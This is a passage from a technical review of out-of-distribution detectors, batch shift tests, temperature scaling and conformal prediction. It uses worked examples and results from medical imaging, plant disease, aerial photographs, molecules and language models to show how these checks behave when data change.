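Researchers call such a check an *OOD detector*. It gives each input a novelty score and flags inputs that score above a cut-off. A developer who has only familiar data can choose the cut-off so that, say, 95% of familiar inputs pass. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains, this controls false alarms but not misses, which depend on unfamiliar inputs the developer has not yet seen. Below, a detector's AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random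 familiar one. Its *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the cut-off lets through 95% of familiar ones.

### How the checks work

A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each label k and converts these scores into probabilities p_k. The simplest detectors reuse those numbers. They flag an input if its largest probability is low, if its entropy H is high, or if its energy E is high:

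$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k \qquad\qquad E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores, while energy also depends on their size. Raw scores of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as 5 and 0, but a lower energy, which counts as more familiar. These checks need no training data and almost no computation. However, *CORE* (2026) points out that raw scores reflect only what the network's final layer uses to choose between labels, so these checks miss an unfamiliar image that produces a confident answer.

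Other detectors look one step earlier, at the network's *features*, the list of numbers that the final layer receives. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here f(x) is the input's features, μ_c the average features of the training examples in class c, and Σ their covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a difference count for more in directions where the training examples vary little. A nearest-neighbor detector instead measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, so it doesn't assume that the examples in each class cluster neatly around their average.

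Suppose a leaf-disease network has two features and two labels, rust and blight. The first feature separates the diseases, and the second describes the texture of the background. Rust photographs average (3, 0) and blight photographs average (−3, 0). Within each label, the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The final layer uses only the first feature, taking its value as the raw score for rust and the negative of that value as the raw score for blight.

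| Photograph | Features | Confidence | Energy | Distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rusted leaf | (3, 0.5) | 99.8% | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaf that could have either disease | (0.2, 0) | 60% | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| Farmer's hand | (4, 5) | 99.97% | −4.0 | 10.0 |

The hand is 1 standard deviation from the average rusted leaf on the first feature and 10 on the second, so its distance is √(1² + 10²), or about 10. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept the hand and reject the ambiguous leaf. A distance cut-off of 3, which about 99% of ordinary leaves would pass if the features are normally distributed, would reject the hand and accept the ambiguous leaf. Energy would rank the hand as the most familiar of the three photographs. The distance check works only because the network still computes the background feature. If training had discarded that feature, the hand would be 1 standard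 deviation from the average rusted leaf.

Ensembles offer another signal, which is whether their models agree. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, their disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If two models both give 50% to rust and 50% to blight, their disagreement is 0 and the leaf is simply ambiguous. If one is 99% sure of rust and the other is 99% sure of blight, their average is still 50% for each disease, but their disagreement is 0.92 bits. Monte Carlo dropout, which gave mixed results on crop maps, gets its varied predictions from a single network.

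Disagreement between models measures epistemic uncertainty about the label, which is not quite the same as novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that as the amount of familiar training data grows, models converge on the same answers, even on unfamiliar inputs. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, a detector based on epistemic uncertainty got worse as the training set grew.

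Some methods train the network so that distances between its features better reflect differences between images. Two of them, DUQ and DDU, estimate how densely training examples fill the feature space around an input. This estimate fails if the network gives very different images the same features, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty during training and DDU limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The SNGP classifier in the RETFound study was a simplified relative of these methods.

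The simplest checks don't use the network. They compare an input's location, date, device or detected language with the values in the training data, which could catch mistimed crop images. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes another failure they could catch, in which a hospital's image system sends scans of other body parts to lung software. The check works only if the file records the body part correctly, and it can't reveal a new disease in a scan from a familiar machine. A new value also doesn't prove that there is a problem. In the comparison of 14 languages, some models lost far more accuracy in Tamil than other models did, so a detected language is a useful warning only if someone has tested that model in it.

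### Everyday photographs and medical images

Most detectors were developed on everyday photographs, and their ranking on those photographs is a poor guide to their ranking on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks: recognizing dividing cells in tumor tissue, identifying instruments in gallbladder surgery, and distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy brains. The table gives AUROC for images that resemble the training data but differ in content or context, such as other tumor types, other operations and brains damaged by stroke.

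| Check | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 92% | 97% | 99% | 12% |
| ViM (features and output) | 63% | 81% | 98% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63% | 76% | 96% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbor | 62% | 55% | 98% | 63% |
| Maximum probability | 56% | 50% | 54% | 92% |
| Dropout | 56% | 50% | 53% | 92% |
| Energy | 57% | 40% | 49% | 92% |

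Output-based checks were close to chance, and energy was worse than chance on the surgery images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, output-based checks did better than feature-based ones. ViM, which uses both outputs and features, came closest to working on both kinds of image, with an average AUROC of 81% on the medical images and 72% on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer labels, so their features form tighter clusters, but they did not test this explanation.

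The leading method's score probably overstates how well it would work in a hospital. The method measures distance at every layer, including early ones that respond to color and texture, so it easily detects a new stain or scanner. It did much worse on a tumor type photographed at the same institution with the same scanner as the training images. Its developers also designed it to learn how much each layer matters from examples of unfamiliar images, and Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors on such examples too. But a hospital may not know in advance what its unfamiliar images will look like.

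The surgery images show how output-based checks can do worse than chance. The classifier's confidence averaged 79% when it identified a grasper, a common surgical instrument, in familiar images, but 94% when it gave the same answer for images of robotic surgery on pigs. The features of the pig images mostly lay near the grasper cluster, perhaps because the classifier tended to use that label for any instrument that did not clearly match another label.

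A study at Oxford trained models on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on images that had these marks. To isolate this effect, the researchers edited the marks out of each test image and compared the model's predictions on the two versions. A ruler or annotation could make the model more confident, partly because of correlations in the training data, so feature-based checks were typically better than confidence at recognizing the marked images. However, they were typically worse than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers recommend using the two kinds of check together.

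Features can also fail to reflect a change in the input. Even the leading method had trouble detecting light smoke in the surgery videos, probably because a network trained to identify instruments retains little information about smoke elsewhere in the image. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that if a model is trained on a single kind of image and its features contain almost nothing except what separates the labels, a change in anything else barely affects the nearest-neighbor distance.

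### Training a detector on examples of the unfamiliar

If developers can predict what kinds of unfamiliar input will arrive, they can train a detector on examples. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did this for a model that outlines lung tumors in CT scans. The model outlined at least one supposed tumor in almost 90% of unsuitable scans, which came from patients with other conditions or healthy organs. The detector, RF-Deep, cuts out four blocks around the supposed tumors and uses the tumor model's own network to extract 1,488 features from each. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then estimates how likely the scan is to be unfamiliar.

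| Check | Blood clot in the lung | Chest scan, no Covid | Kidney cancer | Healthy abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Deep | 95.8% (15%) | 93.3% (26%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| RF-Deep, this kind absent from its training | 91.2% (26%) | 91.0% (43%) | 99.8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |
| Mahalanobis | 87.3% (45%) | 84.5% (59%) | 99.2% (3%) | 99.2% (3%) |
| Maximum probability | 88.6% (38%) | 86.6% (49%) | 95.7% (23%) | 94.6% (34%) |

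Each cell gives AUROC, then the miss rate in brackets. Mahalanobis distance used features from the same network but no examples of unfamiliar scans, and it missed about half of the other chest scans. RF-Deep's results for unseen kinds may somewhat overstate its performance, because when the researchers withheld one chest collection from training, the other was still in the training data. Each kind of scan also came from its own collection, so the forest may have learned some differences between hospitals as well as between diseases.

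Li and colleagues suggest that examples help so much because only a few features are informative for a given kind of unfamiliar image, and the rest add noise to the distance. Choosing the best features for a known kind raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But those features made detection of other kinds worse, so a detector tuned to expected problems may be weaker on unexpected ones.

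A related method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier itself to give low-confidence predictions on examples of unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues tried it, the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. RF-Deep avoids this drop because it leaves the tumor model unchanged.

In *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, Dong, Zhou and Fuentes (2025) improved the detection of unfamiliar plant diseases without using examples of them. They trained networks on PlantVillage photographs of 12 kinds of healthy leaf and tested whether the networks could flag 26 kinds of diseased leaf as unknown. Their detector averages three scores: an output score such as energy, the similarity to the closest training photograph in the trained network's features, and the same similarity in the features of the original network,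 before it was trained on leaves. The original network's features may include details that the trained network has lost.

With the full training set, energy alone had a miss rate of 7.9% on one standard network, and the combined score cut this to 1.2%. With only 16 photographs per kind of leaf, the combined score cut the miss rate from 68% to 22%. The network identified healthy leaves with 100% and 98.5% accuracy in the two cases, so high accuracy on known classes did not guarantee that it would detect unknown ones. Field photographs, unlike these laboratory ones, would also have unfamiliar backgrounds, so the detector might flag healthy leaves as readily as diseased ones.

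### Unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

Withholding answers on unfamiliar inputs can block more correct answers than wrong ones, even if the novelty detector is perfect. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to classify aerial scenes and tested it on a second collection with equivalent labels. Accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. If a detector recognized every image from the second collection and the system withheld those answers, it would block 84 correct answers in every 100 to prevent 16 wrong ones.

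An input's novelty still gives some indication of whether the model will be wrong. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) found that models for intensive care and fall risk made worse predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. How much this indication helps depends on the kind of novelty and the task.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. They wanted to protect a classifier that recognizes which part of the fetus an image shows. They trained three more classifiers on the same images to predict the scanner, the image type and the mother's body-mass group, using information stored with each image. They then applied eight ways of estimating uncertainty, including entropy, dropout, a lightweight ensemble,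 DUQ and DDU, to all four classifiers.

The scanner classifiers were best at recognizing images from another site and from African clinics with simpler machines, while the anatomy classifier was best at recognizing unfamiliar anatomy from the original site. But when Wong and colleagues tested how to decide which images the anatomy classifier should leave unanswered, its own uncertainty generally worked better than the scanner classifier's, even on images from the other site and from Africa. A scanner classifier responds to texture and noise, which may change without affecting the answer. Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use one kind of check to monitor for changes in their data and another to decide which patients to refer.

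Conversely, a model that abstains when uncertain is not necessarily abstaining on unfamiliar cases. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this with a model that predicts how readily drug-like molecules dissolve in fat and whether they enter the brain. All the test molecules had core structures absent from the training data. For each one, the researchers measured novelty (how unlike the closest training molecule it was) and *local label variance* (how much the measured property varied among the 10 most similar training molecules). The table shows rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

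| | Fat solubility: model's uncertainty | Fat solubility: actual error | Brain entry: model's uncertainty | Brain entry: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Local label variance | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

For both properties, the model's uncertainty followed local variance more than novelty. After adjusting for local variance, its correlation with novelty almost disappeared, at 0.07 and 0.05. For brain entry, this uncertainty was a sensible basis for abstaining, since the errors also followed local variance and the least certain tenth of molecules had almost five times the average error rate. For solubility, the errors followed novelty somewhat more closely, so the model's uncertainty gave too little weight to novelty. Adding conformal prediction did not change which molecules the solubility model would abstain on.

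Similar molecules can have truly different properties, so high local variance does not necessarily mean the measurements are noisy. Local variance also rises with novelty, because an unusual molecule's neighbors are less similar to it, so the two are hard to separate completely. The study used one type of model and a small ensemble, and neural networks might behave differently.

Srivastava and Kassetty also tested whether abstention improves a practical decision. They picked 124 molecules for testing based on predicted solubility, and 61.5% of them had the high solubility they wanted. When they first excluded the most uncertain fifth of molecules, this fell to 59.1%. Excluding the most novel fifth instead gave 60.7%, which was not clearly different from the result with no filter.

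### Language models

Many standard detectors assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but most language models write text. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarization model that receives a recipe. Its detector scores a text using information from individual tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. The detector improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in summarization and translation. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), further training on familiar text can make language models better at detecting unfamiliar text.

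Other work uses OOD methods to look for errors instead of novelty. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next token as a classification, so they can use these methods to detect false statements in reasoning tasks. Their detectors work on a single answer and need no extra training.

Looking at a model's internal states may add little to detecting errors from its output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined all the information available from a model's output into one strong error detector. Adding the model's internal states raised the detector's AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. This fits the Oxford result, in which the output predicted errors better than features did, although features were better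 for recognizing novelty.

A check that misses an unfamiliar text does not always cause harm. Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested whether its uncertainty could flag sentences from two other collections, SNLI and QNLI. This check missed over 95% of the SNLI sentences and over 92% of the QNLI ones. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of them correctly. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so the model's labels do not fit.

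### Why slight shifts are harder to detect

Detectors work well when familiar inputs all get similar scores and unfamiliar ones get very different scores. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) expresses this as a bound on the false-alarm rate. If the average scores of the two groups differ by Δ, the familiar scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the cut-off is halfway between the averages, the rate is at most 4σ²/Δ². When the gap is 10 standard deviations, at most 4% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. At 4 standard deviations, the limit is 25%, and at 2 or fewer the formula gives no useful limit.

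When inputs differ only slightly from the training data, a detector may score them almost or exactly the same as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could recognize dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.54, because features that distinguish cats from trucks don't distinguish cats from dogs. Newer detectors have the same problem. The one in *Geometry over Density* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.547 when distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, two similar collections of small photographs. Azizmalayeri found that existing methods could detect obvious cases in medical records but struggled with subtle shifts.

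The problem shrinks slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of a very large network, which had been trained on internet-scale data, to separate familiar images from similar unfamiliar ones. Even with labeled examples of both, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95%, and the best ordinary detector did worse.

There is also a theoretical reason why familiar data alone can't provide the best detector. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the ideal score is a ratio:

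$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

The numerator is how common the input x is among unfamiliar inputs, and the denominator is how common it is among familiar ones. A developer can estimate only the denominator. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Among familiar cases, −3 is rarer than 2, so a check that flags rare values would flag −3 first. But −3 is about 3,000 times as common among familiar cases as among unfamiliar ones, while 2 is about 7 times as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones.

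*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. Detection becomes learnable if they are at least a fixed distance apart. This may explain why detectors do well on tests where the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones, but images from a new camera or a slightly different group of patients are not separated in this way.

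Tests in which unfamiliar inputs differ only slightly from familiar ones are also easy to build wrongly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test in which the class labeled "unfamiliar" had been part of the detector's training data. The detector correctly treated the class as familiar, so it got an AUROC of 0.326, apparently far worse than chance. When the researchers kept the class out of training, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

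### Testing a batch of inputs

A shift that is hard to detect from one input can be easy to detect from a batch. Suppose the novelty scores of familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed and their averages differ by one standard deviation. The AUROC for single images is then 0.76, within the range of 0.71 to 0.77 that Almansour and Tonguz measured for six detectors on aerial photographs. The average score of 16 independent images varies a quarter as much as a single score, so the same difference amounts to four standard deviations, and the AUROC for batches is 0.998. If only half of the images in a batch are unfamiliar, the AUROC is still 0.92.

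Batch tests compare recent inputs with a reference set from the model's original setting. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that the best approach was to pass both sets through a trained classifier and compare its outputs statistically. In one version, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each label measures the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions of predicted probabilities. The significance level is stricter when there are more labels, because each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

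The other common test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares features:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{\kappa}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{\kappa}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{\kappa}_{\text{ref,new}}$$

Each term is the average similarity κ between pairs of inputs, taken within the reference set, within the new batch, or between the two. If both come from the same distribution, the result is close to 0. To judge whether it is unusually large, one compares it with the results of repeatedly pooling the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating. The review *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends KS as a general-purpose test and MMD for data with many dimensions.

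The right choice also depends on what has changed. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tests on the model's output were best at detecting a change in how common a disease was. But with batches of 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. When the proportion of women in a set of chest X-rays changed, the output test detected this less than 5% of the time.

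The researchers therefore run both tests, then try to identify the cause. They estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new batch, resample the reference set to match, and compare the features again. If the difference disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence alone. If it remains, the images have changed, and they then compare outputs to see whether prevalence has changed too.

Larger batches help but don't guarantee detection. In the aerial study, one test detected most shifts with 16 images, while another needed far more to be reliable. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the benchmark from *Failing Loudly* with batches of 1,000. When the researchers altered images and also changed how common the labels were, the tests detected every shift in handwritten digits but only about 60% in small everyday photographs. When the only change was removing images of one class,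 MMD detected 60% of shifts in digits and 27% in photographs, while KS tests detected at most 27% and 13%.

A batch test also can't run until enough inputs have been collected, and it doesn't show which individual answers are wrong. It can't detect concept shift if the inputs and outputs look the same as before.

Some detectors adjust their cut-off to recent inputs to keep up with gradual change. But scores can rise either because familiar inputs have drifted, for example as a camera lens ages, or because unfamiliar inputs have started to arrive. The cut-off should move only in the first case. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the two cases can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no amount of unlabeled data can always tell them apart, and someone has to look at some of the flagged inputs.

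## Do calibration and statistical guarantees survive a change of context?

Calibration and statistical guarantees usually don't survive a change of context unless someone updates them with data from the new context. If only the mix of cases has changed, unlabeled inputs are sometimes enough for the update. If the same input now has a different answer, only newly confirmed answers help.

### Temperature scaling

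Neural networks are often overconfident even on data like their training data. According to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, one reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores z_k by a single number T before turning them into probabilities:

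$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer leaves the network unchanged and chooses the T that makes the right answers to held-out examples most probable. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Suppose a leaf-disease model gives rust, blight and mildew raw scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| T | Rust | Blight | Mildew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
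| 4 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Rust comes first at every temperature because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling therefore never corrects a wrong answer. It can slightly change how cases rank by confidence, but only when there are three or more labels.

The right T depends on the model's accuracy. If rust is the correct answer for about two-thirds of the leaves with these scores, T should be about 2. If leaves in another region produce the same scores but rust is correct only half the time, T should be about 4. A model that still uses 2 will report 67% confidence there, and the mistake can't be detected from its scores. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to fit T come from the same distribution as later cases. A temperature tuned on labeled data from the old context often fails to transfer, according to *Bridging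 Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), and choosing a suitable fixed one requires labeled data from the new context. The paper's method sets a large general-purpose model's temperature without labels, by matching its predictions on the new inputs to those of a second model. The second model is typically somewhat overconfident after a shift, so a close match doesn't guarantee good calibration.

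The resulting error can be large. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained simple classifiers on the outputs of 15 image encoders to recognize white blood cells, using pictures from a single collection. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.004 on that collection and averaged 0.35 on three others taken with different equipment. Because the classifiers were already well calibrated on the original collection, the temperature fitted there was close to 1 and reduced the error on the others only to 0.32. Lehmann and colleagues found the same with cloudy satellite images.

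A few labeled images from the new equipment helped much more:

| Labeled images from the new collection | ECE on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

Such a small number of labels is enough because the temperature is the only number to fit. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that fitting a single number protects against overfitting but can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Choosing a threshold that keeps errors below a limit takes more labels, and Du and colleagues needed at least 200 per language to come close to their target. A better temperature also doesn't make the classifiers more accurate. Their F1 was 34% to 72% lower on the other collections, so well-calibrated confidence would often be low.

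Sharma and Tapadiva also tried a correction that needs no labels. It shifts and rescales the encoder's outputs to allow for the new equipment, using the classifier's guesses to give each cell type equal weight. Together with the original temperature, this reduced the ECE to 0.25, which is still far too high for the classifier's confidence to be reliable.

A temperature fitted in the old context can also increase confidence in wrong answers. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to find a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs in one collection of chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from another hospital system. The networks had been underconfident on 202 validation images from the first collection, so the fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. In a yes-or-no task, a temperature below 1 increases confidence in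 every answer, right or wrong. Average confidence in wrong answers on the new X-rays therefore rose in all four tests, for example from 0.72 to 0.76. This would have been acceptable if calibration had improved overall, but the ECE barely changed.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, such as "disease B or disease D" for a patient, and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labeled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose a developer has 19 labeled leaves for this purpose and allows a miss rate α of 10%.

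1. Score the calibration cases. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability.
2. Take the quantile. With n calibration cases, the cutoff is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the developer takes the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If the three highest are 0.62, 0.75 and 0.88, the cutoff is 0.75.
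3. Build the set. For a new leaf, include every disease whose score would be at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives rust 60%, blight 30% and mildew 10%, the set is rust and blight. If it gives them 90%, 7% and 3%, the set is rust alone.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new leaf is like the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. In 18 of those ranks it is no higher than the cutoff, so the set contains the right disease at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. Lowering the allowed miss rate also enlarges the sets, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains. With this score, the set for an ambiguous case can be empty, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025).

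*Conformal coverage*, the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, is an average over all cases and can be much lower for some groups. Srivastava and Kassetty found this when predicting whether drug-like molecules enter the brain. When calibration and test molecules came from the same mix, the right answer was in 93% of sets overall but in only 79% of sets for molecules that stay out of the brain, which were less common. Calibrating each class separately can fix this but makes the sets somewhat larger.

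The counting argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration cases and the new case together, nobody could use the data to guess better than chance which one was new. This holds for cases drawn at random from the same clinic in the same period, but usually not for cases from a new clinic, because its patients, equipment or diseases differ. Suppose leaves in a new region have older infections, and the model gives the right disease less than 25% probability in 30% of cases. The sets will then miss the right disease 30% of the time instead of 10%. The procedure has no step that would detect this, and the sets may be no larger than usual.

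### Calibration data from old and new molecules

Srivastava and Kassetty measured how much the source of the calibration data matters. They tested the same model on the same structurally new molecules and changed only the calibration set. The model predicted a range for each molecule's fat solubility, and 90% of the ranges were supposed to contain the measured value.

| Target | Conformal coverage, familiar structures used for calibration | Conformal coverage, new structures used for calibration |
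|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.2% |

The model was more accurate on familiar structures, so calibrating on them made the ranges too narrow for new ones. At the 90% target, calibrating on new structures widened the average range by about 15%.

A broken assumption doesn't always lower conformal coverage much. For brain entry, coverage was 96.8% with familiar structures and 95.2% with new ones. Part of the excess over the target came from a rule against empty prediction sets, but coverage with familiar structures was still 94.5% without it. A team with labels only for familiar structures could not have known in advance which of the two properties would keep adequate coverage.

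The same problem affected a guarantee about choosing molecules. Srivastava and Kassetty used *conformal selection* to pick molecules with high fat solubility while limiting the *false discovery rate*, the average share of picks that are wrong. Each molecule gets a p-value, roughly the share of calibration molecules that had a higher predicted solubility but were not highly soluble. The method then picks the largest group of molecules whose p-values are all low enough for a group of that size. To pick 50 of 832 at a 20% limit, for example, all 50 p-values must be at most 50 × 0.2 / 832, or 0.012. When the calibration molecules had familiar structures, 30.3% of picks were wrong on average, well above the limit. When they had new structures, the average fell to 16.5%, but the method picked nothing in a third of the runs.

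The new calibration molecules worked because the researchers drew them and the test molecules at random from the same group. A laboratory would first have to measure several hundred new molecules (428 in this study), and do so again if its chemistry changed.

### Reweighting the old cases

Collecting labels in a new context can be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the old ones. If the new context has more of some kinds of input and fewer of others, the old calibration cases can count for more or less to match. The weight of an input x is

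$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where the numerator is how common such an input is in the new context and the denominator is how common it was in the old one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced conformal prediction with these weights.

Suppose a clinic calibrates on 100 photographs, 80 sharp and 20 blurred. Its sets miss the right diagnosis for 4 of the sharp ones and 6 of the blurred ones, which is 10% overall. At a second clinic, 60% of photographs are blurred. The miss rate there will be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30%, or 20%. To correct this, each sharp photograph gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each blurred one a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The clinic then raises the cutoff until the missed photographs carry only 10% of the total weight. (The exact method also gives a weight to the new photograph, so the cutoff can vary from case to case.)

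This weighting makes calibration less reliable. The 20 blurred photographs now carry 60% of the weight, so the 100 labels have an effective sample size of about 50, by the usual formula (Σw)²/Σw².

Reweighting needs labeled cases from the old context and unlabeled inputs from the new one. A common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use the odds it assigns. The guarantee then holds under three conditions:

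- The link between input and answer must be the same in both contexts. If a fever comes to mean something else while patients' charts look the same as before, every weight is 1 and the cutoff does not move.
- Every kind of input in the new context must also occur in the old one, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. If the clinic had calibrated on sharp photographs alone, no weighting could show how often the model fails on blurred ones.
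- The weights must be accurate. The 2019 study got correct conformal coverage with estimated weights on a low-dimensional example, but an image contains many thousands of values, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) warns that the method relies on a good estimate of what may be a high-dimensional ratio.

The 2022 work instead uses weights fixed in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. This can limit the loss of conformal coverage when the heavily weighted cases resemble the new ones, but a team may not know how closely they do.

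Correcting for label shift, in which diseases become more or less common but look the same, requires weights based on the disease instead of the input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) attributes the conformal version of this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas. The new disease rates are usually unknown, but one can estimate them from how often the model predicts each disease and how often it confuses one disease with another.

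That estimate becomes unreliable if the images have changed too, because the model then makes different mistakes. Sharma and Tapadiva tried such a correction on the blood-cell images, varying how common each cell type was. The correction lowered F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, by 0.035 on average. Part of this loss may be due to the measure, which gives rare cell types as much weight as common ones, while the correction favors types it estimates to be common.

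Failed reweighting does not prove that the link between input and answer has changed, because badly estimated weights can cause the same failure. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes this point about language models used as judges.

### Certifying the answers a model gives

To limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts, which conformal sets don't do, a team can certify an acceptance threshold. It fixes the threshold, labels a fresh sample, counts the errors among accepted answers and calculates the highest error rate reasonably compatible with that count. If this upper limit is at most 10%, the team can promise that at least 90% of accepted answers are right, which is a precision of at least 90%.

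*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels this takes. To certify 90% precision with 95% confidence, a team must label at least 29 accepted answers if none is wrong and, by the same formula, 46 if one is wrong. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 regions, raises this to 450 per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%. This helps explain why 300 labels often weren't enough to certify a threshold for a new language in Yao and colleagues' tests.

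Priye and colleagues then tested what happens to a certified threshold when the data change. They used models that sort requests to a digital assistant by purpose. In the data used for certification, about 6% of requests were out of scope, meaning they matched none of the purposes on the models' list. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, precision fell to 0.753, below the target of 0.90.

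Exact reweighting, which used the true shares of out-of-scope requests, restored precision to 0.935, but the models then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, they answered 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, still below the target. At those average rates, exact reweighting gives about 30 wrong answers per 1,000 requests and estimated reweighting about 91. Reweighting could work here only because the original data included some out-of-scope requests to give more weight to.

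In another test, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some confident, correct answers into errors, to imitate a change in the link between input and answer. Reweighting could not correct for this, because the inputs were exactly as common as before. When 5% of these answers became errors, new labels restored precision to 0.913, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no threshold passed and the models answered nothing. This is roughly as expected, because if a tenth of the confident answers are wrong at random, no threshold can bring the error rate safely below 10%.

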